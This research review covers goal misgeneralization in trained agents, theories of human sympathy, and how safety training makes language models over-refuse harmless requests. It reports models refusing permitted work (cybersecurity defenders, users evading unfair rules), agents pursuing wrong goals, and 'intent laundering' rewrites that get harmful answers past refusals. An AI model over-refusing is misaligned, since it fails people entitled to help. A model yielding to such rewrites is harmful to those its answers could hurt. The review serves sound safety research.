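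| Policy | Payoff at ρ = 0.9 | Payoff at ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Goes only by colour | 21.6 | 2.4 |
| Goes by colour but leaves defectors | 23.7 | 8.6 |
| Watches behaviour | 23.7 | 21.3 |

The highest possible payoff is 24, so even the crudest policy does well before the shift. The other two policies differ by only about 0.03 points, so an agent has almost no reason to learn to watch everyone. After the shift, watching everyone raises the payoff by 12.7 points. Training therefore rewards watching behaviour least when colour is most reliable, which is also when a reversal would do the most damage.

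The colour-only agent also does worse after the shift than an agent that never cooperates. In the paper's example, defecting earns 1 per round whatever the partner does, or 8 over eight rounds. Cooperating without looking earns more only if more than a third of the chosen partners cooperate (3ρ > 1).

### Agents that can read a record

Language models make better use of behaviour when they have a written record of it. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) put language-model agents into societies of eight, each divided into two groups with arbitrary names such as Blue and Gold. The agents shared out points for ten rounds and received a log of who had given what to whom. Each agent then made a series of one-off decisions about how to divide ten points.

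When the agents could not keep any points themselves, a group label alone had a large effect. In the models that showed this effect, the in-group member typically received about 6 points more than the out-group member. When agents could keep points, the difference fell to about 2. The history of past rounds then mattered more, adding 3.5 to 8 points of favouritism in 11 of the 15 OpenAI models. Chen also wrote false histories to see what the agents were responding to. Favouritism nearly vanished when the false history showed the groups treating each other equally, and it reversed when the history showed the agent's own group favouring the other group.

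In the test most similar to the boat race, an in-group member had been stingy and an out-group member generous. Eleven models favoured the generous outsider, while the four smallest favoured the stingy insider. But most models also judged labelled newcomers with no record by how others in their group had behaved, which is again statistical discrimination. The comparison with the boat race is loose, because nobody had trained these models on the game and they could read the record in plain words. A learner in the boat race had to notice four pixels, connect them with how a boat had moved, and remember both.

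### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

The boat-race learners could still find partners and row among unfamiliar bots, but they used these skills to get a partner of the right colour. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization. In a new setting, an agent keeps the abilities it learned but uses them to pursue a goal other than the one its designers rewarded. In an early demonstration, the CoinRun agent ran past the coin but still avoided obstacles and enemies on its way to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues distinguish this from a capability failure, in which the agent blunders about or gets stuck. They argue that goal misgeneralization may be more dangerous, since a capable agent can do more damage than a confused one.

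*Goal Misgeneralization* describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know. During training, an expert bot visited them in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it. The researchers then replaced the expert with a bot that always took a wrong order. The agent kept following and collecting negative rewards. It could observe those rewards, but as in the boat race, it did not act on the evidence that its partner was a bad one. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which is a failure of capability.

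*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses the term goal-environment ambiguity for cases where training cannot distinguish between two goals. In its example, an agent rewarded according to an evaluator's judgements may learn to predict those judgements instead of being honest, even if the evaluator made no mistakes during training. Judging the training cases correctly is therefore not enough if the evaluator can err on later ones.

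### Searching for the cases that tell two goals apart

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) precisely defined this kind of failure in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. For example, a mouse should find cheese in a maze, and the cheese is usually in the top left corner. The true goal is to reach the cheese, and "go to the corner" is a proxy goal. A level of the game is non-distinguishing if every best way of pursuing the proxy is also a best way of pursuing the true goal, as when the cheese is in the corner. It is distinguishing if some best way of pursuing the proxy scores more than a chosen amount *C* below the best possible score on the true goal. A proxy-distinguishing shift occurs when the share of distinguishing levels rises from α in training to β in use.

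Ordinary reinforcement learning aims to maximise the average score over the training levels, and in practice comes within some margin ε of the best average. If scores range from 0 to 1, an agent that pursues the proxy everywhere loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average loss in training is at most α. If α is no greater than ε, training may produce such an agent, which can then lose more than β*C* in use. For example, with α = 0.01, ε = 0.02, β = 1 and *C* = 0.9, the agent loses at most 0.01 in training but can lose more than 0.9 in use. The theorem shows only that this can happen, because it does not model which of the acceptable agents training tends to find.

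The proposed remedy changes how the training program chooses levels. An agent's regret on a level is the difference between the best possible score and the agent's own. In minimax-regret training, a program called the adversary picks levels where the agent's regret is high, and the agent learns to make its greatest regret as small as possible. A mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret whenever the cheese is away from the corner, so the adversary keeps choosing such levels until the mouse learns to look for cheese.

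Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an agent within ε of the best result under this scheme will also score within ε of the best possible in deployment, whatever the mix of levels. A perfect agent has no regret on any level, so an agent within ε of it has an average regret of at most ε on any mix the adversary could choose, including the one it meets in deployment.

The guarantee depends on three conditions. The adversary must find the worst levels, and the guarantee weakens in proportion to its errors. The adversary must also be able to produce the kinds of level that the agent will meet later. Finally, the reward must be correct on the unusual levels, which for a restraint means that someone must already be able to tell harmful cases from harmless ones where the cue is misleading.

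The researchers compared ordinary training on a fixed mix of levels with regret-based training in three maze games. With ordinary training, agents learned the wrong goal until levels that distinguish it from the intended goal made up about 10% of the mix in two games and 1% in the third. In the cheese-in-the-corner game, 1% was enough for every regret-based method they tried.

When distinguishing levels were much rarer, some of the regret-based methods failed too, because their adversaries started from levels drawn at random from the training mix and seldom found a distinguishing one. A method called ACCEL can also edit levels, but in the main experiments its edits could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. When the researchers allowed edits that made this change, ACCEL prevented the failure even when the original mix contained no distinguishing levels.

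A different problem arose in Keys and Chests, where an agent uses keys to open chests and earns rewards only for the chests. An agent trained in mazes with few keys and many chests tends to collect more keys than it needs when keys are plentiful. The adversary needs the best possible score on a level to calculate regret, and the practical method estimated this as the best score the agent had ever achieved there. Agents seldom did well by chance in mazes with few chests, so the estimate was a poor guide to where they were failing, and ACCEL did worse than ordinary training. When ACCEL was given the true best score, it held up well in all three games, even when only one training level in 100,000 was distinguishing. Better adversaries therefore help, but only if they have a good estimate of the best possible score.

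### Which features an agent goes on pursuing

Developers often train a system in several stages, and an early stage may leave a preference that later ones do not remove. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, such as a red cross. They then trained most of the agents in a second stage with a different object. They put each agent in mazes containing two objects, some with colours and shapes it had never seen, and recorded which object it reached first.

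The agents' choices were fairly consistent, although nothing in training had required this. The researchers gave each object a score for each agent. For about 90% of the pairs they had held back, these scores predicted which object the agent would choose more often. Shape usually mattered more than colour. Langosco and colleagues had found the reverse in a different maze game, where an agent trained to reach a yellow line preferred a yellow gem to a red line in 89% of tests. A designer therefore can't assume that an agent will always pick up colour, or any other particular feature.

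Preferences from the first stage persisted after the second. When the two goals shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more and learned less about the new feature. Brown and Young explain this with a model in which an object's value is the sum of its features' values. Training raises the values of the current goal's features until their sum reaches a target.

Suppose, for illustration, that the target value is 2 and all features are equally easy to learn. Training on a red cross gives red and cross a value of 1 each. A black cross is then already worth 1 because of its shape, so training on it raises cross to 1.5 and black to only 0.5. The agent still values red above black, although the latest training rewarded black and not red. If the first goal had been a red ring, black and cross would each have risen to 1.

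A version of the model that ignored the order of the stages predicted the agents' choices almost as well, so order explains only a small part of the differences between agents. The experiments used one type of network, one learning algorithm and one training run per agent. If restraints form in a similar way, a marker learned early could keep some influence even after later training rewarded attention to behaviour. An agent would also learn less about behaviour from later examples that still contained the marker. The experiments are only indirect evidence for this, since the agents were reaching for objects and had no harm to avoid.

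A marker can also switch an agent's whole behavior. In *Model Organisms for Generalization Resistance Under Distribution Shift* (2026), researchers trained a language model to imitate a mixture of policies and gave it identical questions with one of two formatting tags. Reinforcement learning on questions with one tag reduced its performance on questions with the other tag to zero. The researchers built the model to show that this was possible, and they caution that failures that arise naturally may look different.

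### Sympathy as a reward with a switch

In all these cases the reward was correct, but the agent learned to rely on the wrong feature. Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, proposes that in humans the reward itself depends on a marker. He sets out this hypothesis in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024) and develops it in *Social drives 1* (2025).

In Byrnes's account, the brain learns by reinforcement, and innate circuits supply the rewards. Some of these circuits contain crude detectors for other people, which respond to faces, voices and ways of walking. The detectors turn on an internal signal that Byrnes calls "thinking of a conspecific" (a member of the same species). When the signal is on and the other person registers as a friend, that person's apparent pleasure is rewarding and their apparent suffering is punishing. Byrnes calls this sympathy reward. He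 is confident that animals have innate detectors for their own species, but describes the circuits he builds on them as speculative and "oversimplified at best". He also doesn't know where in the brain the signal would be.

A detector for faces and voices can't by itself explain why people care about a friend who is far away. To explain this, Byrnes distinguishes generalization before the reward signal from generalization after it. In his example, evolution can build a detector for a spider in view, but not for the knowledge that one is behind you. If the brain generalized only after the reward signal, by learning to avoid situations that resemble punished ones, the unseen spider would seem bad at first because it resembles the visible one. But no punishment would follow, so the brain would soon learn that unseen spiders are fine, and closing your eyes would bring relief.

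Generalization before the signal avoids this. A separate learning system learns which thoughts tend to accompany the detector's response, then triggers the response itself when those thoughts occur. The thought of an unseen spider now brings a real punishment each time, so the fear lasts. Similarly, the thought of an absent friend can trigger the signal for a person, so news of the friend's suffering is painful even when the friend's face is out of sight. Learning during life thus extends the narrow innate cue to many cases that the detectors would miss.

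The extension is imperfect, and Byrnes lists five ways sympathy can fail to respond to someone who is suffering. The observer may not be paying attention, may not see the sufferer as a person, may see them as an enemy, may regard them as unimportant, or may wrongly believe they are doing well. Dehumanization works mainly through the second, for instance when someone attends to a person's deformities instead of their face, or thinks of them as a machine. All five are missed harms, but sympathy can also respond to things that cannot suffer, as when someone worries about a teddy bear's welfare. If that concern stops anyone from mistreating the toy, it is a false restraint.

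Sympathy also gives people a reason to turn it off, because another person's suffering is unpleasant to think about. Helping is one way to end the unpleasantness, but people can also look away or decide that the sufferer is an enemy, less than human, or not really suffering, which usually takes less effort. This differs from the tag models, where a mimic gains by displaying a false cue, because here the agent with the restraint gains by failing to notice a true one.

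Byrnes therefore thinks the harder question is why anyone pays attention to a suffering friend at all. Part of his answer is that people enjoy imagining that others admire their compassion. He also mentions love, and the way anxiety pulls attention back to a problem.

### Whether empathy needs a switch

Beren Millidge takes the opposite view in Conjecture's *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (2023), arguing that empathy arises by default, without any special circuit for recognising others. A brain can't experience every situation in advance, so it has to learn a reward model, which predicts how good or bad a new situation will be. The brain also represents "I am in pain" and "someone like me is in pain" in similar ways, because separate sets of concepts would be wasteful. A reward model that has learned that the first is bad will therefore tend to treat the second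 as bad too.

On this view, empathy begins as an error of generalization, which evolution and experience then adjust. Empathy should therefore be stronger towards those who resemble the observer, and common among mammals. Millidge cites experiments in which rats would not pull a lever for food if doing so gave another rat a painful shock. He also cites a brain-imaging study of Israeli-Jewish and Palestinian-Arab adolescents, who first responded with empathy to both groups, then suppressed that response to the out-group.

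Byrnes and Millidge give the marker opposite roles. Byrnes holds that sympathy stays off until something registers as a person, while Millidge holds that empathy extends to anything similar enough to oneself and that an out-group marker turns it down. The adolescents' responses fit Millidge's account well, but they do not rule out Byrnes's, since an out-group member's face could trigger the signal for a person before the observer registers an enemy. The rat results don't settle the question either, because Byrnes also expects animals to have innate detectors for their own kind.

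Byrnes's main objection in *Against empathy-by-default* is that people would learn from experience not to respond to another person's reward as if it were their own. A child who loves tofu may at first expect to love feta because the two look alike, but one bite corrects the mistake. Likewise, a baby who enjoys hugs might briefly enjoy seeing someone else get one, but watching brings none of the sensations that made hugs rewarding, so the reward model soon learns the difference. Byrnes accepts that the brain uses some of the same concepts for both situations, but he denies that this overlap can keep someone caring about others for a lifetime unless a further mechanism prevents the correction.

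A commenter on the post suggested that the environment might keep young children from unlearning the association between other people's well-being and their own, because they depend on the people around them and the association is accurate. Byrnes replied that people drop many childhood habits once their circumstances change, and he saw no reason for this one to survive financial independence.

His objection also assumes that learning never stops. Once a network's training has ended, concern that had spread to others by mistake would remain, because later experience would not correct it. The boat-race learners kept their preference for a colour through 50 test episodes for the same reason.

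## How safety training ties refusal to harmless wording

Most of the wording in a request for help making a fake testimonial video is harmless. People write "can you help me" in all sorts of questions, and they make videos for many good reasons. Safety training pairs the whole request with a refusal, so a model can learn to associate refusal with the harmless parts as well as the harmful one. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, call this harmless wording a refusal trigger and test whether models learn to refuse it.

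### Refusal triggers

The safety training they studied minimises a weighted sum of two penalties:

loss = α × (penalty on harmful requests) + (1 − α) × (penalty on harmless requests).

The penalty on harmful requests is small when the model gives the refusals in its training data, and the penalty on harmless requests is small when it gives the helpful answers. The weight α lies between 0 and 1. At α = 0.2, harmless examples count four times as much as harmful ones, and at α = 1, harmless examples don't count at all.

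To find the triggers, the researchers had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, list the harmless events in each harmful training request and rewrite the request so that only those remained. They kept the rewritten request if GPT-4o would answer it, and otherwise tried again. For example, a request about how to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal documents from an office became a trigger about how to get into a filing cabinet and retrieve documents "legally and securely". GPT-4o then wrote three versions of each trigger, each further from the original than the last. The most distant version of this one is about how to obtain documents safely from an office, and doesn't mention the filing cabinet.

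The table shows how often a version of Llama 3 refused these requests. Its makers had modified it to refuse very little, so nearly all the refusals come from the new training.

| Harmless request | Before safety training | α = 1 | α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 3.6% | 100% | 71.4% |
| Same content in other words | 3.2% | 100% | 70.6% |
| One detail dropped | 3.2% | 99.6% | 64.3% |
| Several details dropped | 2.0% | 96.4% | 45.4% |

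The results at α = 1 are weak evidence for triggers, because nothing in that training penalises a model for refusing everything. The results at α = 0.2 are more informative, because that model also learned from harmless examples. It refused less as requests moved away from those in its training data. Rewording the requests made almost no difference, but dropping details did. The model therefore seems to have reacted to filing cabinets and documents as subjects, not just to particular words.

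In a version of Llama 2 trained at α = 1, the researchers also compared activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it processes a request, for the triggers and for a set of general chatbot requests called Koala. The Koala requests that the model refused had activations more similar to those of the triggers than the Koala requests it answered did. This is a correlation, but we would expect it if refusal spreads from the triggers to requests that the network represents similarly.

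### How refusal spreads to lookalikes

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, explain this spread through learning dynamics, the study of how training on one example changes a network's output on another. Training changes values that the network uses for every request. If a step of training teaches the model to refuse request *x*, the change in its probability of refusing another request *x*′ is roughly

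ΔP(refuse | *x*′) ∝ *K*(*x*′, *x*),

where *K* measures how far the two requests depend on the same values in the same way. Formally, it comes from the inner products of their gradients, which record how the output for each request would respond to a small change in each value.

An invented example shows the effect. A model computes a refusal score for each request by adding the weights of the features present, out of three: a harmful aim, an alarming word and the form of a question. All the weights start at zero. Each time the model learns to refuse a request, the weights of that request's features rise by 1, and each time it learns to answer one, they fall by 1. A harmful request has all three features, a harmless lookalike has the word and the question form, and an ordinary question has only the question form.

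| What the model has learned | Score of harmful request | Score of lookalike | Score of ordinary question |
|---|---|---|---|
| To refuse one harmful request | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| To refuse one harmful request and answer one ordinary question | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| To refuse one harmful request and answer one lookalike | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Training the model to refuse the harmful request raises the refusal scores of all three requests, each in proportion to the number of features it shares with the harmful one. Training it to answer an ordinary question removes its general tendency to refuse questions, but the lookalike's score stays positive. Only training it to answer the lookalike removes the weight on the alarming word. This also lowers the harmful request's score from 3 to 1, leaving a smaller margin before the model stops refusing real harm.

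Lu and colleagues observed the same pattern in real models. They trained three models on 20,000 general instructions and 1,000 harmful requests with safe refusals, following the recipe of Bianchi and colleagues. As training went on, the models refused more harmful requests, but also more harmless ones that resembled them. The smallest model's probability of refusing to describe how a hurricane forms, a request with nothing alarming in it, rose to about 10% during the early and middle stages, though the model still answered.

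The researchers also estimated *K* for 25 harmful requests, 25 lookalikes and 25 ordinary ones. The overlap between harmful requests and lookalikes was high from the start and hardly changed, so the training had taught the model to refuse without teaching it to tell the two apart. Some of this overlap comes from the test itself, because the harmful requests and lookalikes were taken from XSTest, where they were written to resemble each other closely.

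### When every refusal begins the same way

The wording of the model's own answers matters too. A typical refusal in a safety dataset starts with a stock sentence such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request" and then gives reasons. To separate these two parts, Kim and Kim trained Llama 3.1 on 1,024 general instructions and 256 harmful requests, changing only the form of the answers to the harmful requests. They then tested it on XSTest's harmless questions.

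| Training answers to harmful requests | Harmless questions answered |
|---|---|
| Stock refusal, then reasons | 39% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then reasons | 44% |
| One of 15 differently worded refusals, then reasons | 55% |
| Reasons, then refusal | 60% |
| Reasons only | 71% |
| Reasons only, naming the requested act | 80% |

Adding "Thank you for asking!" to the start of every answer in the reasons-only data cut the share of harmless questions answered from 71% to 44%, even though the phrase conveys no danger. A likely explanation is that a network can learn when to use a fixed opening just by detecting that a request resembles the safety examples, and an alarming word is often enough for that. Explaining what is wrong with counterfeiting money, however, requires it to take account of what the person asked for.

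In another experiment, Kim and Kim added the stock refusal only to answers about requests that contained one chosen word, about 51 of the 256. When the word was "shoot", the share of harmless "shoot" questions that the model answered fell from 88% to 72%, while the shares for "kill" and "steal" questions barely changed. The result for "money" is less clear, because the model answered fewer harmless "money" questions whichever word the researchers chose, and only slightly fewer still when they chose "money". Each figure comes from 50 questions, so a 16-point drop is eight questions.

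Leaving out the stock refusal made the model slightly less safe. Its compliance rose from 2% to 6% on one set of harmful requests and stayed at 2% on another. The model resisted requests disguised to get past safety training about equally well with and without the stock refusal.

OpenAI made a related change for GPT-5, which it released in 2025. It trained the model to give the most helpful answer that is still safe, a method it calls safe-completions, instead of training it to sort requests into those to answer and those to refuse. OpenAI reports that GPT-5 was safer and substantially more helpful than o3, an earlier model trained to refuse harmful requests, especially on requests with both harmless and harmful uses. The two models differ in many other ways, but the company also saw the improvement in controlled experiments.

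### Harmless training data that matches the triggers

Developers often try to reduce over-refusal by mixing general instructions into safety training. But these instructions rarely contain the harmless wording that triggers refusal, such as a mention of filing cabinets, so adding more of them puts almost no extra penalty on a model that refuses every request with a trigger. Xue and colleagues therefore used the triggers themselves as harmless training data, paired with helpful answers. They compared 248 of these examples with about 22,000 general instructions from the Alpaca dataset.

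| Llama 3, by test | Before safety training | With general data | With matched data |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chatbot requests refused (Koala) | 5% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
| Difficult lookalikes refused (OR-Bench) | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| School maths problems refused | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| Database queries refused | 0.8% | 99.1% | 5.4% |
| Harmful requests fulfilled (SORRY-Bench) | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |

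The matched data greatly reduced over-refusal, but the model still refused four times as many Koala requests as before safety training. Xue and colleagues write that their method brings refusals below that starting level, but their table shows otherwise for this model. The matched data also made the model less safe, raising its attack success rate (the share of harmful requests it fulfils) on SORRY-Bench from 1.4% to 8.0%. This may be because, as in the three-feature example, training the model to answer harmless lookalikes also reduces the pressure to refuse the harmful requests they resemble.

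The comparison probably overstates how well the repair works, because it starts from an unusually bad model, one that refuses nearly all school maths problems. The models that Lu and colleagues trained on similar general data did not do this. Training with reinforcement learning gave a more moderate result. Refusals on Koala were only 6.7% with general data, and matched data lowered them to 4.4%, slightly below the starting level. On the difficult lookalikes, refusals fell from 98.5% to 57.1%, but attack success on SORRY-Bench tripled, from 8.2% to 25.3%.

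Developers need harmless examples that very closely match their own harmful ones. When the researchers built the harmless data from triggers with one detail dropped, the model refused 54.6% of Koala requests, almost as many as with general data. Attack success was 3.5%, lower than with the full triggers, so the closest examples are also the ones that weaken refusal most.

Lu and colleagues tried to avoid this conflict by separating harmful requests from lookalikes before safety training. They used contrastive learning, which trains a network to produce similar activations for examples of the same kind and different activations for examples of different kinds. They applied it at a middle layer of each model, using 250 lookalikes from XSTest and 500 harmful requests, and left the later layers unchanged. They then ran ordinary safety training. The aim was to make *K* in the formula above small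 first, so that learning to refuse a harmful request would have little effect on a lookalike.

After this preparation, Llama 3 answered 85% of the lookalikes in OR-Bench, up from 59%, while its rate of safe responses to harmful requests fell only from 93% to 91%. A mid-sized model from Alibaba's Qwen family went from answering 34% of the lookalikes to 71%, and its rate of safe responses fell from 95% to 94%. The smallest model improved on both measures. Llama 3 lost some general knowledge, as its accuracy on one set of science questions fell from 45% to 39%.

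The researchers also tried adding the XSTest lookalikes to the safety training. This did not change Llama 3's score on OR-Bench and raised the mid-sized Qwen model's score only to 53%. Because the harmful training requests came from a different dataset, the lookalikes did not match them closely. By Xue and colleagues' reasoning, extra harmless data should help least in such cases.

### What current models refuse

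XSTest was the first test dedicated to over-refusal. Its 250 harmless questions cover ten types, including words with two meanings, figures of speech and violence in fiction. The test is now too easy for its scores to separate the leading models. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) ran ten public tests on six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in August 2026. The models refused 0.4% to 2.8% of XSTest's questions, but 15.2% to 45.2% of those in FalseReject, a newer and much larger set of harmless questions that look harmful.

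Developers have had three years to train on XSTest, as Lu and colleagues did, which may explain part of the difference. A low score on it shows that a model can handle those questions or similar ones, but is weak evidence about other kinds of lookalikes. Jordan also found a sign that refusals depend on more than the topic. He took 265 refused requests for something usable, such as instructions or code, and rewrote them to ask for an explanation of the same topic. The models consistently answered 263 of the rewritten requests.

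Models refuse some types of harmless question more often than others. Yuan and colleagues extended XSTest to 12 types and tested four models. All four answered every question asking for a definition, even one about the composition of sarin gas. But DeepSeek-Coder, a model built for programming, fully refused 64% of questions about the private details of fictional characters, such as Harry Potter's social security number, even though answering them could not have harmed anyone.

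The researchers then tried fixes that need no retraining, such as rephrasing the request without the alarming word or telling the model to ignore that word. These made models answer more harmless requests, but could also weaken their refusal of harmful ones, since an alarming word is sometimes there because the request is harmful.

Comparisons between models show a similar conflict. OR-Bench, a set of 80,000 machine-written harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, found a correlation of 0.89 between how safe 32 models were and how often they over-refused. This describes only the models built by then and doesn't prove that safety requires over-refusal. Anthropic reports, for example, that Opus 5 had among the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model while still handling harmful requests well. Mythos 5.1 also rarely over-refused, but Anthropic found that it gave undesirable responses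 to harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

A refusal rate alone can't show which of these a developer has achieved. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) therefore measured how well models discriminate between harmless and risky biology. They wrote 47 sets of three protein-design requests, each with the same task but a different target. In one set, for example, the targets are a human protein, a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium, and a bacterial toxin. They then used Youden's index,

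*J* = (share of risky requests refused) − (share of harmless requests refused).

The index *J* measures how well a model distinguishes risky requests from harmless ones, and a model that refuses everything or nothing scores 0. Across 19 models, refusal rates on the same requests ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. xAI's Grok 4.20 had the highest index, 0.787, although six models refused more often. Claude Opus 4.7's index was 65% lower than earlier versions', and it was no better at detecting risky requests, so its extra refusals were of harmless ones.

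These refusals may not come from the model's own training. Weidener and colleagues attribute Anthropic's strict refusals to the company's access system rather than to case-by-case reasoning by the model, because nearly all of them carried the same reason code. Such a system can include a separate classifier, like the one that diverted almost all biology questions when Anthropic launched Fable 5. The testing firm Vals AI saw Fable 5 refuse almost all cybersecurity questions too, according to the DeepLearning.AI article *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. Other evaluators reported that it refused about 35% of a test of long tasks and flagged science questions as "cybersecurity or biology".

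### Defenders who use attackers' words

Computer security is a hard case for any restraint that depends on vocabulary, because defenders have to discuss the same exploits and malware as attackers. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) studied 2,390 requests, all legitimate, from a US competition in which student teams protect live systems against professional attackers. They used three models from 2024: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3.

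The models refused 12.2% of all requests, counting vague answers as refusals. They refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening, which means closing off weaknesses before an attacker finds them, 34.3% of requests about analysing malware, and none about reading logs. They refused 30.5% of requests that contained a term such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of other requests.

These terms still explain only a small part of the problem. The three percentages imply that about 5% of the requests contained one, and that these produced fewer than 40 of the 291 refusals. Campbell and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict which requests the models would refuse, and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A classifier that used only the presence of offensive terms or a claim of authorisation scored 0.572, while one that used embeddings, which are numerical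 summaries of a request's whole content, scored 0.827. The models had apparently learned to refuse a subject area, much as Llama 3 had learned to refuse questions about filing cabinets.

The models refused 21.8% of requests that said the work was authorised, with a phrase such as "I'm on the blue team", and 11.6% of those that did not. The students may have mentioned their role mainly in sensitive requests, which would explain some of this difference. But when the researchers removed the phrase from the same requests, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%, so the phrase itself seems to have caused some of the refusals. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models have learned to associate claims of authority with people who make them falsely, which could lead models to refuse people who make them honestly.

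Developers have since released much stronger models, and telling defenders from attackers has become more urgent. OpenAI says the cybersecurity safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models. It acknowledges that they also hinder some harmless users, who can retry a blocked request on a less capable model. This option makes a mistaken block less disruptive, but it doesn't make the safeguards more accurate.

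### Guards against hidden instructions

Similar errors occur in defences against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions for a model in a web page, an email or other text. Some developers fine-tune the model to resist such instructions. Others screen its input with a guard model, a separate classifier that judges whether text is safe. Both kinds of model learn from example attacks, which tend to contain words such as "override" and appear late in a prompt.

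Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) report in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* that inserting a single attack-related word can raise false refusals by up to 50%. The figure comes from one guard, LakeraGuard, which flagged 9.1% of ordinary harmless prompts and 58.5% of a different set of 113 harmless prompts with three attack-related words added. When the researchers removed those words, LakeraGuard still flagged 47.7% of the set, so the words explain about 11 points of the rise. Removing them had a larger effect on a guard from ProtectAI, whose rate fell from 53.9% to 23.8%.

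Fine-tuned models were less sensitive to the words. On the 113 prompts, the defence raised their refusal rates by at most about 12 percentage points. The position of a question affected them much more. When the researchers put two harmless general-knowledge questions in one prompt, a fine-tuned Llama 3 refused 6% of the first questions and 90% of the second. Without the defence, the rates were 0.5% and 4%. The model had learned to associate the end of a prompt with attacks. Anyone who knows of such a cue could plant it to provoke refusals.

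### Refusing to help break a bad rule

All these tests assume that a refusal is mistaken only if the request is harmless and breaks no rules. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) consider requests that involve breaking a rule that doesn't deserve to be followed. For example, a tenant might want to get round a housing policy that discriminates against families, or an employee might want to avoid a workplace rule that the employer changed retroactively. Rule-breaking often accompanies harm, so a model may learn to refuse it regardless of whether the rule is good.

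The researchers tested 18 model configurations on 1,290 invented cases, including a control group in which the rule was fair. The models declined to help in 75.4% of the cases with an indefensible rule. Many of these cases required knowledge that could be dangerous in itself, such as how to defeat a security system, but the models also declined in 59.6% of the cases that required no such knowledge. The researchers counted a response as declining if it left the user unable to do what they had asked for help with, even if the model offered sympathy or explained how to appeal, so some of the responses counted this way would have been useful to a real person.

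The models often discussed the flaw in the rule and then declined anyway. An AI judge found that more than half of the responses that declined considered whether the rule deserved to be followed, though human reviewers thought its count was too generous. Llama 2 had behaved similarly on XSTest, where it recognised that a question was about a video game and still refused. In such cases, better understanding of the request would not be enough, because the model's assessment doesn't control its answer.

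Some of this caution is defensible, because a model cannot check whether a landlord discriminates or an employer changed the rule, and a user with a bad purpose can invent such a story as easily as adding "in a video game" to a request. But in the cases with no dangerous content, helping a user who lied would usually do little harm, and the models still declined more often than they helped.

Making a model more willing to help does not by itself make it better at distinguishing indefensible rules from fair ones. Grok 4 helped users evade 58% of the indefensible rules, far more than any other model, but also 33.5% of the fair ones. That 24.5-point difference is only slightly above the average of about 20 points for all the models.

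## Harmful requests without alarming words

If a model refuses mainly because of alarming words, it should miss harmful requests that contain none. *Jailbroken* (2023) gave an early account of two reasons safety training can leave such gaps. One is competing objectives, where a model's training to follow instructions outweighs its training to refuse. The other is mismatched generalization, where the model understands a kind of input that its safety training didn't cover. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) traces this mismatch to the relatively small amount of safety data, which makes a model prone to overfit to the patterns in it.

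Mismatched generalization explains why there are gaps, but not where they are. To test whether the gaps occur where alarming words are absent, researchers have to use requests that are still harmful without those words.

### What the standard test sets contain

Many safety evaluations can't settle this question because nearly all their harmful requests sound harmful. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) audited AdvBench and HarmBench, two widely used sets of harmful requests, and found that phrases such as "steal sensitive information" and "without getting caught" kept recurring. Some of these phrases, including the second, are made up of ordinary words that sound incriminating only together. Golchin and Wetter argue that even unskilled people with harmful aims rarely write so openly.

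Many of AdvBench's 520 requests are also near-copies of each other. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, over 45% scored at least 0.95 against another request, and over 11% were almost exact copies. At a looser threshold of 0.85, only about 11% of the requests were unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample of school maths problems. HarmBench was much less repetitive, with 16% duplicates at that threshold. A model that refuses one request will probably refuse its near-copies too, so a high score on AdvBench is weaker evidence of safety than a high score on 520 distinct requests would be.

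Golchin and Wetter then removed the alarming cues while trying to preserve the harmful aim, and tested ten models, including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 3.7. The table shows the average attack success rate. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 instead of Sonnet 3.7 on StrongREJECT, another set of harmful requests.

| Test set | Original requests | Cues removed |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 3.9% | 87.5% |
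| HarmBench | 10.6% | 79.1% |
| StrongREJECT | 3.5% | 88.1% |

An answer to a rewritten request counted as a success only if an AI judge found it both harmful by the standard of the original request and usable in practice. This makes it unlikely that the models were answering harmless questions. But the rewriting changed the setting of the requests as well as the alarming words, and a change of setting could affect refusal by itself. Golchin and Wetter conclude that alarming cues largely drive refusals, but their comparison shows only the combined effect of everything that changed.

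### Harmful requests that never had the words

Researchers can also study harmful requests that lack alarming words to begin with. Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, used a list of trigger words fixed in advance to sort existing requests into four groups of 120. The table shows how often the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B refused them.

| | With trigger words | Without trigger words |
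|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100% | 100% |
| Harmless | 59% | 8% |

Both groups of harmful requests came from AdvBench, so they were similar in style and differed mainly in vocabulary. The model refused every request in both groups. If it had depended on trigger words alone, it would have answered many of the harmful requests that lacked them.

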